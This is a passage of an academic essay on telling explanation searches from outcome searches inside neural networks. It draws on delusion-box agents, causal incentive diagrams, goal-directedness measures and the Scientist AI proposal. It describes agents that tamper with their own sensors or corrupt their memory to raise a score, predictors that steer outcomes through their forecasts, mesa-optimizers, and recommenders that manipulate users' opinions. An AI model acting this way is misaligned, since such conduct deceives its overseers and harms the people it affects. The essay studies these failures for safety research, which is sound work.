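Suppose Emily takes the bribe. She is now certain that there is no child in front of her and that all ten others will come out, at a penalty of 1. If her own credences supplied the weights, her state would look perfect, even though she can see the child. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a rule: someone who knows that the chances differ from her credences should use the chances as the weights. Emily knows that the visible child is there and that the other ten are now certain to come out, so credences of 1 in all eleven children would fit the world perfectly. By the standard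 for states, she should prefer those credences to her own, so her present state is irrational. But if she actually adopted them, each of the ten would have only a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her expected penalty would rise to 5, so she should keep the bribe by the standard for acts.

Konek and Levinstein hold that only the standard for states bears on epistemic rationality. They accept that taking the bribe is the best thing for Emily to *do* if she only wants accuracy, but they regard this as an ordinary practical judgement. Actions other than believing can be judged in the same way. For example, we can rank building the Large Hadron Collider or reading a sister's diary by how much accuracy it would produce. Any action available to a system that pursues accuracy as a goal is therefore a possible means to that goal.

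They compare this to buying a present. You could find out what your partner wants and buy it, or you could buy socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may well produce a better match between gift and desire, but it does so by changing the desire, when the gift is what should change.

The reply gives a sensible verdict on Emily, but is less helpful with self-fulfilling beliefs. For the man at the chasm, any credence matches the chance it produces, so Konek and Levinstein count every credence as rational, including certainty. Their standard for states gives him no reason to become certain, but it doesn't count against him if he already is.

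Marxen objects that their position conflicts with the idea that rational belief aims at acquiring accuracy. A car trader is choosing between two cars with the same market value, and knows that the new one will be worth less than the used one once he acquires it. He would be foolish to ignore that drop, even though how a car came to have its value isn't what makes it valuable. Likewise, if accuracy is something to acquire, a believer should consider how adopting a belief will affect its accuracy.

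Carr sees the same conflict. She favours rules with fixed weights because they preserve the usual principles for updating beliefs on evidence. She argues that anyone who adopts these rules has to give up the claim that rational belief aims at truth, and she accepts that consequence.

The handstand case illustrates Carr's argument. Suppose your credence in success is 0.5 before you settle on a new one. If you keep weighting worlds by that credence, certainty of success has an expected penalty of 0.5, because half the weight falls on worlds where you fail. Yet you know that if you were certain, you would succeed, and the penalty would be 0. So 0.5 can't be the penalty you expect for actually being certain. Carr concludes that rules of this kind evaluate credences as mathematical objects, even in worlds where nobody has those credences, and that philosophers still have to explain why anyone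 should care about the result.

Fixed weights are easy to explain in an internal search. The fault-finder's candidates are entries in a list, not yet beliefs, and the program compares them with a log that stays the same whichever entry it selects. A process for finding out what happened should use fixed weights, so the feature that Carr finds puzzling in a theory of rational believers is a useful one to look for in a network.

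Carr also rejects an earlier appeal by the philosopher James Joyce to the difference between acts and states. Joyce drew a comparison with a pill that makes you choose badly later. Taking the pill can be a good act even though the later choice is bad. Carr replies that the handstand case lacks this structure, because being certain of success is not wrong in itself. Only the policy of jumping to certainty can be criticised, and that is the policy to follow if you are pursuing accuracy.

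Joyce also proposes what Marxen calls the Epistemic Ratifiability Solution. A more accurate set of credences makes Emily's honest ones irrational only if it would still look best after she adopted it. The bribed credences fail this condition, because once Emily held them, she could see that being certain of all eleven children would fit the world better. But Marxen points out that Sony's pessimism passes, because once he is certain of doing badly, he won't prepare, and his certainty will be well founded. Checking whether a network's beliefs are stable would similarly catch some cases of changing the world to suit a belief, but miss those where the belief is self-fulfilling.

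Richard Pettigrew instead defends the bribe. On his view, people judge Emily by the rule of thumb that beliefs should match the evidence, and this rule is reliable except in bizarre cases like hers. Marxen's everyday examples are meant to undermine this defence, because a rule that failed in such common cases would be a poor rule of thumb.

Consequentialists about belief hold, roughly, that beliefs are rational if they promote what is epistemically good. Greaves thinks her cases show that this view, at least in its popular accuracy-based form, doesn't match our ordinary idea of epistemic rationality. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie is less certain that verdicts like the one on Emily refute the view, because if a simple theory gave reasonable answers in enough central cases, its odd answers elsewhere might be discoveries. He nonetheless argues that the view fails in a much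 wider class of cases. Caie describes Konek and Levinstein's position as non-consequentialist, though they describe it as fully consequentialist.

We can test an internal search without settling what rationality requires, but we need to know what a given score rewards. The two sides largely agree on that. If a score measures the accuracy that would result from adopting a belief, taking the bribe raises the score.

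### One quantity that falls in two ways

In active inference, a single quantity covers both changing one's mind and changing the world. An agent has a model of how its sensory readings arise, and it tries to minimize its free energy:

free energy = D(estimate, posterior) − log P(readings)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's current estimate of the readings' causes is from the posterior, and is zero when they match. The other term is the agent's surprise, which is high when its model gives the readings a low probability. Revising the estimate can reduce only the divergence, but acting can change the readings and so reduce the surprise.

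The pump's three faults had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and posteriors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the program's estimate still equals the priors when the log arrives, the divergence is about 0.40 (using natural logarithms). The log had a probability of 0.30, so the surprise is 1.20 and the free energy is 1.60. Updating the estimate to the posterior lowers the free energy to 1.20, and changing the estimate again can't lower it further for that log. But if the program could act to get a next log that its model gave a probability of 0.9, it could reach a free energy of about 0.11.

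An inspector using the naive criterion would have no reason to object to this objective, because it compares readings, estimates and probabilities, which are all inside the agent.

Critics of the theory have asked why an agent that minimizes surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, replied that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal whose model predicts food, light and company would find a dark room very surprising and leave.

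The reply works only if those expectations don't adapt to the room. An ordinary belief that there will be food should weaken after several hours in the dark without any. If the expectation persists and leads the animal to go out and find food, it has the direction of fit of a desire.

When a prediction and a signal disagree, the agent's precision settings help determine whether it revises the prediction or acts to make it true. Precision is the reliability that the agent assigns to a signal or a prediction. For example, suppose a robot built to shake hands has an arm whose position ranges from 0 (at its side) to 1 (fully extended). Its model predicts that the arm is extended, but its joint sensors indicate that it isn't. In a simple version of the theory, the robot's estimate of the arm's position is an average of the prediction and the sensor reading, weighted by precision.

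If the prediction has a precision of 1 and the sensors have a precision of 9, the estimate is 0.1, and the robot revises its prediction to match an arm that is down. If the precisions are swapped, the estimate is 0.9. The robot keeps its prediction, and its motors move the arm until the sensor readings match the prediction. The original prediction, "my arm is extended", has the same content in both cases, so reading that content from the robot's internal state wouldn't show whether it was a belief about the arm or an instruction to move it.

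Researchers disagree about whether a theory like this can do without desires. Klein (2018), in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?*, argues that the dark room is a serious problem for purely predictive accounts of motivation, and that their solutions are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain*, similarly argue that minimizing the mismatch between expectations and reality leaves important parts of cognition and behaviour unexplained.

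Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reply in *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology* that the conflict is mostly about vocabulary. They distinguish models of movement, which need no desires, from models of decision-making, which contain terms that are written as probabilities but function as desires. In their simulations, an agent leaves a dark room for different reasons depending on how they set those terms.

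Their reply seems right about the decision models, and it supports a functional reading of direction of fit. Writing a preference as a probability doesn't turn it into a belief. But the reply also means that calling a system's objective "prediction" shouldn't reassure anyone.

### A planner's score is about predictions too

The naive criterion also misclassifies ordinary planners. Before any water moves, the valve-chooser ranks its three valves by predicted flow, a number in its memory. A prediction is a belief in the broad sense that the criterion uses, so taken literally, the valve-chooser's objective refers to its own beliefs, and the criterion classifies it as benign. The same is true of any planner that evaluates its plans before carrying them out.

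What an objective is about does not distinguish the two programs. The predicted flow is about water, but "blocked filter" is just as much about a filter. If being about something outside the program makes a search suspicious, then the fault-finder's search is suspicious too. The criterion either passes both programs or fails both, depending on how one understands "refers to".

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider idealised agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own sensory inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent would use the box to give itself high rewards. An agent whose objective was to predict its inputs correctly would also use it, to make those inputs easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent they compare, only the one that seeks knowledge behaves as expected.

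The prediction-seeking agent is a counterexample to the naive criterion. Its objective concerns only whether its own predictions are correct, yet it pursues that objective by tampering with the signals it receives.

*Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a way to avoid this kind of self-delusion. The agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then calculates utility, the measure of how good an outcome is, from the model instead of directly from the observations.

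Suppose the valve-chooser can either open a valve, which has a 90% chance of restoring the flow, or splice the sensor cable so that the sensor always reports normal flow while the pipe stays dry. If it scores options by the probability that the sensor will report normal flow, the splice scores 1 and the valve about 0.9, so it splices the cable. If it scores them by the probability of flow in its model of the pipe, the splice scores 0 and the valve 0.9, so it opens the valve.

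Switching to a model-based score makes the program better at affecting the pipe, even though the score now refers to an internal model. The naive criterion therefore gives the wrong answer. An inspector using it would see that the utility function takes the program's own model as its input and conclude that the program was not trying to affect the world.

The fix also requires the program to judge the splice with its current model, which includes the fact that the cable supplies fake readings. If the program instead scored actions by what it would believe afterwards, it could do just as well by damaging its own memory until it believed that the water was flowing. That objective would refer even more directly to the program's own beliefs and give it a reason to corrupt them.

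### The same objective without the effects

In all these cases, the trouble comes from the route by which a score can improve. A path through the world is a causal route that runs from a system's output, through its effects outside, back to the quantity being scored. In the delusion box the path is short, since it goes out to the agent's own sensors and straight back in. In Sony's case, it runs through his preparation and his exam. (For people like Emily and Sony, the "output" is the belief itself, because other people can detect it or because it changes what they do.)

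One can check that the path is responsible by removing it and leaving the objective alone. Suppose the summerhouse children can no longer read Emily's mind, and each comes out to play with a chance of 0.5 whatever she believes. Her best credence about each of them is 0.5, and her total expected penalty becomes

(1 − x)² + 2.5

The penalty is now 2.5 for believing what she sees and 3.5 for denying that the visible child is there. In the handstand case, if the chance of success is 0.5 regardless of confidence, the penalty is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and 0.5 for certainty, so becoming certain is no longer rewarded either.

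Emily is still minimizing the same penalty on the same eleven beliefs. She does best to deny what she sees if the path is in place, and to believe it otherwise. An inspector could not have predicted which to expect from any description of what her objective refers to.

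## The criterion as a causal condition

If the path through the world causes the problem, the criterion should test for that path. An internal search is an explanation search if no candidate gains score along a path through the world, and an outcome search to the extent that some candidates do. Researchers studying AI incentives have used causal graphs to define several closely related conditions.

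In a causal graph, an arrow from variable A to variable B means that A directly influences B. An intervention, written do(A = a), sets A to the value a from outside and removes the arrows into A. For example, a stalled pump makes its pressure gauge read zero, so a reading of zero is evidence of a stall, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't stall the pump.

### The two pump programs as graphs

In the fault-finder's graph, an arrow runs from the fault to the log, and arrows run from the log and the candidate diagnosis to the score. The winning candidate becomes the printed diagnosis, which influences what the repair crew does and, through that, tomorrow's flow. The program's output may therefore affect the world a great deal, but no arrow runs from the crew or the flow back to the log, because the log was complete before the search began. The intervention do(diagnosis = "blocked filter")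 would change what the crew does but not any of the scores.

In the valve-chooser's graph, arrows run from the command to the valve, then to the flow, then to the score. Since the score uses a forecast of the flow, the program in effect simulates do(command = "open the second valve") in its model of the pipe and scores the candidate by the result. The criterion therefore has to count paths in the program's model as well as in the real pipe.

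A fault-finder may also simulate effects. To score "blocked filter", it might work out how a blocked filter would lower the pressure and what the log would then look like. This causal chain starts from a hypothesis about the pump rather than from the program's own output, so it isn't a path through the world in the relevant sense.

We can measure how much a candidate gains from being released by computing its score twice, once with the effects of its release and once assuming the program releases nothing. The difference is always zero for the fault-finder. For the valve-chooser, it is all of the predicted flow, since the pipe stays dry if no valve opens. For the diagnostic program with a bonus for a quick restart, it is the bonus.

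### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs that mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities the decision-maker tries to maximize. In the paper's terms, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if the decision-maker can influence its own utility through X.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and maximizes clicks. The posts influence clicks directly and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. To isolate the indirect route, they imagine that the user sees the posts the system chose but holds the opinions that some other posts would have given her. If this would change an optimal system's expected clicks, the system has an incentive to control her opinions.

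Suppose that political posts harden a user's opinions, and she clicks on such posts 60% of the time once her opinions have hardened and 30% of the time otherwise. If showing political posts is the system's best choice, the expected click rate is 60%. If she saw the same posts but had the opinions that apolitical posts would have left her with, the rate would be 30%. The posts' effect on her opinions therefore adds 30 percentage points to the click rate. A graph allows this kind of incentive for a variable only if it has a directed path from the decision through that variable to the utility, in this case from posts to opinions to clicks.

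Everitt and colleagues' other main example is close to a pure predictor. A university uses a model to predict new students' grades and wants the predictions to be accurate. Accuracy depends on both the prediction and the grade, but the prediction doesn't influence the grade, so the model has no incentive to control grades. The prediction can influence only its own accuracy, as any scored output can influence its score. If the university showed the predictions to teachers, who then gave more help to students with low predicted grades, the graph would gain an arrow from prediction to grade. The model could then have an incentive to control grades, although its objective would be the same.

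The path has to start from the decision. Under an earlier definition, which lacked this requirement, an incentive existed wherever an agent would do better if it could set a variable at will. By that standard, the fault-finder has an incentive to change the log, since its preferred hypothesis would score better if the log fitted it perfectly. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes the earlier definition for including events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about. Under the newer definition, the fault-finder has no incentive to change the log, because nothing it prints can alter a finished log.

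Control incentives are properties of an objective and its surroundings, derived by assuming an optimal decision-maker. They are useful for checking a training objective before training a network on it. To apply them to an internal search, an inspector would have to draw the diagram with the search's own score as the utility, which may differ from the training objective.

### Adapting to a different world

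*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition doesn't require knowing the objective in advance.

They illustrate this with a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. If someone swaps the probabilities for the cheese and the mouse starts going left after enough trials to learn this, its earlier choices depended on where they led. The same is true if it starts going left after the ice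 changes so that it usually slips, since going left would then be the better way to reach the right-hand square.

A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any plug an engineer could design. But the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent.

It is less clear whether a thermostat is an agent. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep working as before and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with* its design process is an agent on this definition. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning similarly. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the trained policy generally does not, because its parameters no longer change.

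An internal search may be an exception. The valve-chooser's code never changes either, but if the engineers tell it that the first valve's command now opens the third, it will recalculate and may send a different command. A network with frozen parameters could do the same if its inputs described the new wiring and it contained an outcome search, but not if it had only memorized which command usually works.

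The fault-finder counts as a non-agent under this test, provided that the test changes only what its output does. Suppose the crew mixes up its labels, repairing the bearing when the printout reads "blocked filter" and the filter when it reads "seized bearing". The fault-finder keeps printing the same diagnoses, even if it has information about the mix-up. However, it should change its diagnoses if engineers fit a new type of bearing that fails slowly instead of suddenly, because the same log would then point to a different fault. Adapting to the new bearing is not evidence of an outcome search, because the bearing changes how faults produce logs, not what the printout does.

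Under Kenton and colleagues' broader definition, a predictor considered together with its training would still count as an agent. If the developers began rewarding wrong answers, training would produce a network that gave wrong answers. This adaptation shows that training is directed at the score, as all training is. The criterion instead tests for adaptation to changes in what the output does outside the network.

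### Measuring the degree of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts its behaviour well.

For a single decision, the calculation uses a range of noisy optimizers, each of which picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is zero, the optimizer picks at random, and as β grows, it picks the best action more reliably. The calculation finds the value of β that best predicts what the system actually does, then measures how much better this prediction is than assuming that every action is equally likely.

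If the mouse always goes right, modelling it as a perfect optimizer of its chance of getting the cheese predicts its behaviour exactly. Guessing at random between two options leaves one bit of uncertainty, which this model removes, so the measure is 1 bit. If the mouse goes right 90% of the time, the best-fitting noisy optimizer does too, and the measure is about 0.53 bits. If the mouse goes right half the time, the measure is zero.

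This example illustrates two of the properties that MacDermott and colleagues prove. Multiplying every utility by ten makes no difference, because dividing β by ten cancels it. And a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't influence. If the mouse had the same chance of cheese in either direction, every noisy optimizer would pick at random, and none would predict the mouse's choice better than chance.

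The fault-finder's score on this measure depends on which utility function we test. The score is zero for a function that depends only on last night's fault, because nothing the program prints can affect what happened last night. It is high for a function that rewards accurate diagnosis, because the program reliably prints the diagnosis most likely to be accurate.

Tomorrow's flow is a difficult case for the measure. Suppose the crew repairs whichever part the printout names, and the pump runs tomorrow only if that was the faulty part. The most probable diagnosis is then also the best one to print for getting water. An optimizer of flow would print the same diagnosis as the fault-finder, so with three possible diagnoses the measure takes its highest value, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A search that seeks only the correct explanation therefore looks as goal-directed as possible, because correct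 diagnoses also happen to restore the flow.

The difference would show if the crew's labels were mixed up, so that an accurate diagnosis led to the wrong repair. The fault-finder would keep printing accurate diagnoses and the pump would stay broken, whereas a program seeking flow would print the wrong name to get the right repair. Kenton and colleagues make a related complaint about an older measure, which is based on how far an objective compresses a description of a system's behaviour. They object that it uses only what the system actually does, so it can wrongly classify an accidentally useful rock as an agent.

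MacDermott and colleagues tested their method on policies in small simulated environments. They hope to apply it to interpretability by using utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, so that the method would draw on more than behaviour. They also warn that any policy looks like perfect optimization of *some* utility function if the function can be tailored to the policy's actions. To avoid this, they let researchers exclude the system's own actions from the variables the utility function depends on. The result then depends on which variables the researchers choose.

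### The objection that goals depend on the model

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that this dependence is unavoidable. On this view, such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, so they can't reveal an objective property of the system.

Some of their counterexamples are about goals that a system can't affect. If a maze contains no cheese, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so they argue that the mouse is optimally pursuing the goal. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero for the maze without cheese, but reply that zero is also the highest possible value there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This reply seems weak. If the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, its behaviour in that maze is no evidence about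 whether it wants cheese, so zero is a reasonable score.

Their point about how finely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a network's goals could be ambiguous in the same way. They also note that goals may depend partly on the environment. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking only for something yellow, and someone examining its brain would then find "yellow" but not "cheese".

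The causal criterion avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require naming the goal. If a program changes its command when it learns that the valves have been rewired, its output depends on what that output will bring about. An inspector can establish this without knowing whether to describe the goal as flow, pressure or a full reservoir.

However, the criterion depends on the graph. A graph of the fault-finder that omits the silt valve will show no path from the program's output to next week's inspection, even if the program controls that valve and its score depends on the inspection. Omitting the valve would then be a factual mistake about the pump, not a difference in perspective, and an experiment with the valve would reveal it. The boundary of the system is more a matter of choice, as the example of the thermostat and its designers shows. For an internal search, the developers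 and the training procedure are outside the boundary because the question is about a process in the trained network.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of parameters can serve the same goal. The result is a good reason not to expect a goal to leave the same signature in every network's raw parameters. It is weaker evidence against tests that intervene on a network and observe what changes, since those tests don't require different networks to have the same parameters.

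### The Scientist AI

These definitions help to find goal-directed processing or to predict where it will arise. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, are trying instead to design a training process that does not push a network toward developing goals. They call the design Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the estimate is 0.05.

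The Predictor's target is the posterior, given a broad prior and a fixed dataset. Before training, a separate process rewrites the data to distinguish facts from claims. A measurement goes in as a fact, while most other text becomes a record that a certain person wrote certain words at a certain time. The Predictor then has to explain why people write what they write, and the hope is that it won't learn to imitate them and their goals. Surrounding code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer, using the Predictor to estimate whether doing so would cause harm.

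In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a goal-directed agent as preferring one outcome to another when the two are symmetric, meaning that nothing beforehand favours either. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. An ordinary classifier has no such preference, but a classifier does if its developers artificially give double weight to one class.

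*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full proposal. Its main requirement is that training must not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. This rules out rewards for real-world results and subtler feedback, such as saving several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one that makes the smallest errors after deployment. Bengio had explained in a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that training must exclude anticipated consequences as well as actual ones, since a system that could foresee its effects might otherwise learn to bias its answers to reduce its future errors.

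The Predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as an intervention, so one can ask for the probability of y given do(answer = q). They allow only causal models in which released answers cannot influence the data that the Predictor is training on, so the dataset corresponds to the pump's finished log.

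### Swapping futures that the prior treats alike

Bengio and colleagues state this idea formally as consequence invariance. Suppose a waterworks has two identical pumps, A and B, and a power surge tomorrow will burn out one of them, with equal probability. We can swap each possible world in which A burns out with the matching world in which B does. This swap is a *consequence shuffle*, an invertible rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior, so every event has the same prior probability as the event that replaces it.

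Their model always has many shuffles because it represents future chance events as fair coin flips, and swapping heads and tails doesn't change any probabilities. No shuffle can change an outcome that the past already determines.

For a shuffle σ, let σy be the statement that replaces y, and let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as the predictor Q would answer the shuffled question. Bengio and colleagues define three kinds of invariance, each of which has to hold for every shuffle:

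- A **predictor** is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every question. It must give "A burns out" the same probability as "B burns out".
- An **objective** J, which gives each predictor a loss, is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ). A predictor and its mirror image must have the same loss.
- A **training process** is consequence-invariant if a step from Q to Q′ is exactly as likely as a step from σQ to σQ′.

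The posterior is a consequence-invariant predictor, and the proof takes only a few lines. If D is the dataset, the posterior probability of y given x is

P(y | x, D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D)

where P₀ is the prior. Applying σ replaces y with σy and x with σx, but leaves D alone, because the data lie in the past. The top of the fraction becomes the prior probability of a shuffled event, which by definition equals the prior probability of the original event. The same is true of the bottom, so the fraction doesn't change.

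A predictor doesn't have to be accurate to be invariant. One that answers 0.5 to everything is invariant too. A partly trained predictor almost certainly won't be, because its errors will be lopsided in some way. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance only of the objective and the training process.

They argue that an objective that rewards consequences can't meet this requirement. Suppose pump A is newer, so the waterworks would rather lose B. One predictor exaggerates the danger to A, so the crew protects A and B burns out. A second predictor exaggerates the danger to B by the same amount, so the crew protects B and A burns out. The two predictors are equally inaccurate. If the prior treats the pumps and the predictions about them alike, an invariant objective must give both predictors the same loss. An objective that favoured the predictor that saves A would therefore violate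 the definition.

### A random walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues use an example to show what invariance rules out. A number z starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Before each step, the predictor announces a probability that z will go up, and this forecast influences the step. As long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the actual chance of going up equals the forecast. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so the predictor could steer z by choosing which correct forecast to announce.

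The relevant shuffle is a mirror. It flips the coins behind every future step and replaces each forecast q with 1 − q, so a walk that would have reached 5 reaches −5 instead. An invariant predictor must therefore give the same probability to going up from z as to going down from −z. Call the difference between the forecast and 1/2 the bias, b(z). Then

b(−z) = −b(z)

Functions with this property are called odd. The predictor's bias at 3 has to be the opposite of its bias at −3, and its bias at 0 has to be zero.

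| Position | Bias when steering to 5 | Bias when steering to 0 | Bias when fleeing from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Odd? | No | Yes | Yes |

A predictor that steers the walk to 5 has to push upwards from both −3 and 3, so it can't be invariant. The same argument applies to any target other than 0.

But steering to 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that invariance doesn't rule out steering toward a target that the symmetry leaves unchanged. Such steering can be strong. With the biases in the table, the walk would spend about 78% of its time within one step of 0 in the long run, whereas an unbiased walk would wander further and further away.

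More symmetry gives more protection. In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring, and a random offset after deployment makes every position equally likely. For any two positions, some shuffle then carries one to the other, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them. In general, the strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles exchange an outcome for a distinct alternative that the Predictor's language can express. Bengio and colleagues call this caveat critical and leave its analysis to others.

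The definition also depends on the prior. If the prior made pump A even slightly more likely to burn out than B, exchanging the two would no longer preserve the prior, and invariance wouldn't require equal answers. In the random walk, the mirror works only because the prior assigns equal probability to all possible forecasts. If the prior had instead assigned probability 1 to the released forecasts being those of the predictor that steers to 5, that predictor's answers would match the posterior, and it would count as invariant.

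An inspector also can't easily check for invariance from outside. To show that a predictor violates it, the inspector has to find a shuffle that preserves the prior across the whole world model and moves the events in question. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the property as a specification that an honest target meets, not as a practical black-box test.

### Why invariant training does not certify an internal search

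Consequence invariance limits how training may compare predictors, but it doesn't determine what goes on inside the predictor that training produces. Suppose training starts from a random network, is perfectly invariant, and has some chance of producing a predictor that steers the walk to 5. If the starting distribution is symmetrical, a predictor that steers the walk to −5 is equally likely. The training process as a whole doesn't favor either number, but each of these predictors still steers toward a particular one.

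An inner search could cause such steering. If training favours networks that search because searching helps them predict, it could produce what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, even though the training objective is unusually benign. A network that matched the posterior exactly on every question could not give biased answers, but real training does not achieve an exact match.

Bengio and colleagues consider this possibility and reply that a dangerous inner optimizer would have to either show up in the system's explanations or produce a long series of coordinated wrong answers about harm. Wrong answers raise the training loss, and Bengio and colleagues argue that very few predictors with a given loss make errors that are coordinated in this way.

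### The safety bound

They turn this reply into a theorem. The designers first choose a harmful event and a limit on how much the system may increase its odds, compared with never answering anything. A predictor is *dangerous* if, even with the scaffold checking its answers, deploying it would exceed the limit, as judged by the posterior. They then sort predictors into bands of similar loss. At any stage of training,

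probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are random. C is an enrichment factor, the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If one in a trillion random predictors is dangerous in the worst band, and training can raise the share at most a thousandfold, then the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training could raise the share a trillionfold, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative.

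The proof is simple. The dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is also at most C × R. How strong this bound is depends on how small C and R are.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which would require the Predictor to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each user. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

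The errors would not be independent if an inner outcome search produced them. A single search that scored answers by their effect on the users could produce all 10,000. The relevant share would then be the fraction of predictors with the same loss that contain such a search, which nobody has measured. Showing that such searches are rare among random networks wouldn't establish that this fraction is small, because random networks that predict well are also extremely rare, and R depends on how many of the networks that predict well are dangerous.

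The case for a small C is that invariant training has no signal favouring harm. In his talk, Bengio estimated that random play would find a winning strategy in Go with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Training still finds winning strategies because it rewards them, so the rarity of an outcome protects us only if training doesn't favour it. Consequence invariance removes a direct signal towards harm. An indirect one could remain if dangerous predictors shared some other feature that training favours, and the theorem assumes that this effect is limited. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this assumption by comparing predictors with equal loss and checking whether information available to the training algorithm, such as gradient size, predicts which of them are dangerous.

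The theorem also doesn't rule out every outcome search. A predictor that steered the world towards something harmless, or towards a harm that the designers hadn't listed, wouldn't count as dangerous. The bound offers real safety only if the posterior recognises the relevant hazards, because the posterior is the theorem's standard for danger.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in a single band, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm the claim.

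## Planning inside prediction and inquiry

A search inside a network may contain another search with a different direction of fit, for example when the network predicts what a planner will do.

### Forecasting a chess player

Suppose a network predicts a strong chess player's next move. It could do this by searching for good moves. The network examines three candidates and finds that the player would win 80% of the time after a queen sacrifice, 60% after a rook move and 30% after a pawn push. This inner search scores moves by the outcomes they would lead to, as a chess engine does.

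The network uses the three figures to estimate how likely the player is to choose each move, rather than to play the sacrifice itself. It might treat her as one of MacDermott and colleagues' noisy optimizers, with her chance of winning as the utility and a higher β for a stronger player. If a β of 10 fits her past games best, the forecast is 88% for the sacrifice, 12% for the rook move and under 1% for the pawn push. For a weaker player with a β of 2, the same figures give 49%, 33% and 18%. Finding the right β is an explanation search, because its candidates are levels of skill, scored by how well they fit games that have already finished.

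Suppose a network searches for a chess player's winning move, finds a queen sacrifice, and predicts that she will play it. If she pushes a pawn instead, the network should lower its estimate of her skill. The forecast therefore has the direction of fit of a belief, although it came from a search for winning moves. If her record shows that she never gives up her queen, the network should assign the sacrifice a lower probability, whereas a program playing her side would still choose it.

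An inspector who found only the inner search would see a preference for winning, and an agency detector would probably flag it. The score alone doesn't show whether the network is playing chess or predicting it, so the inspector also has to find out how the network uses the move the search selects. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction for whole systems, between predicting agents honestly and being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes.

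The winning candidate from a search can be put to a different use without any change to the network. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a language model trained only to predict human text often behaves like an agent when it generates text, because it imitates humans, who are agents. Given a document that begins "A skilled engineer typed these commands to restart the pump", a model could predict the commands by simulating the engineer's planning. If other software then runs the predicted commands, the simulated engineer's plan will operate the real pump.

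A person can also follow a forecast as a plan. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of the Scientist AI should refuse questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to synthesize LSD. An accurate prediction of the chemist's behaviour would also give the user a recipe.

### Choosing what to work out and what to find out

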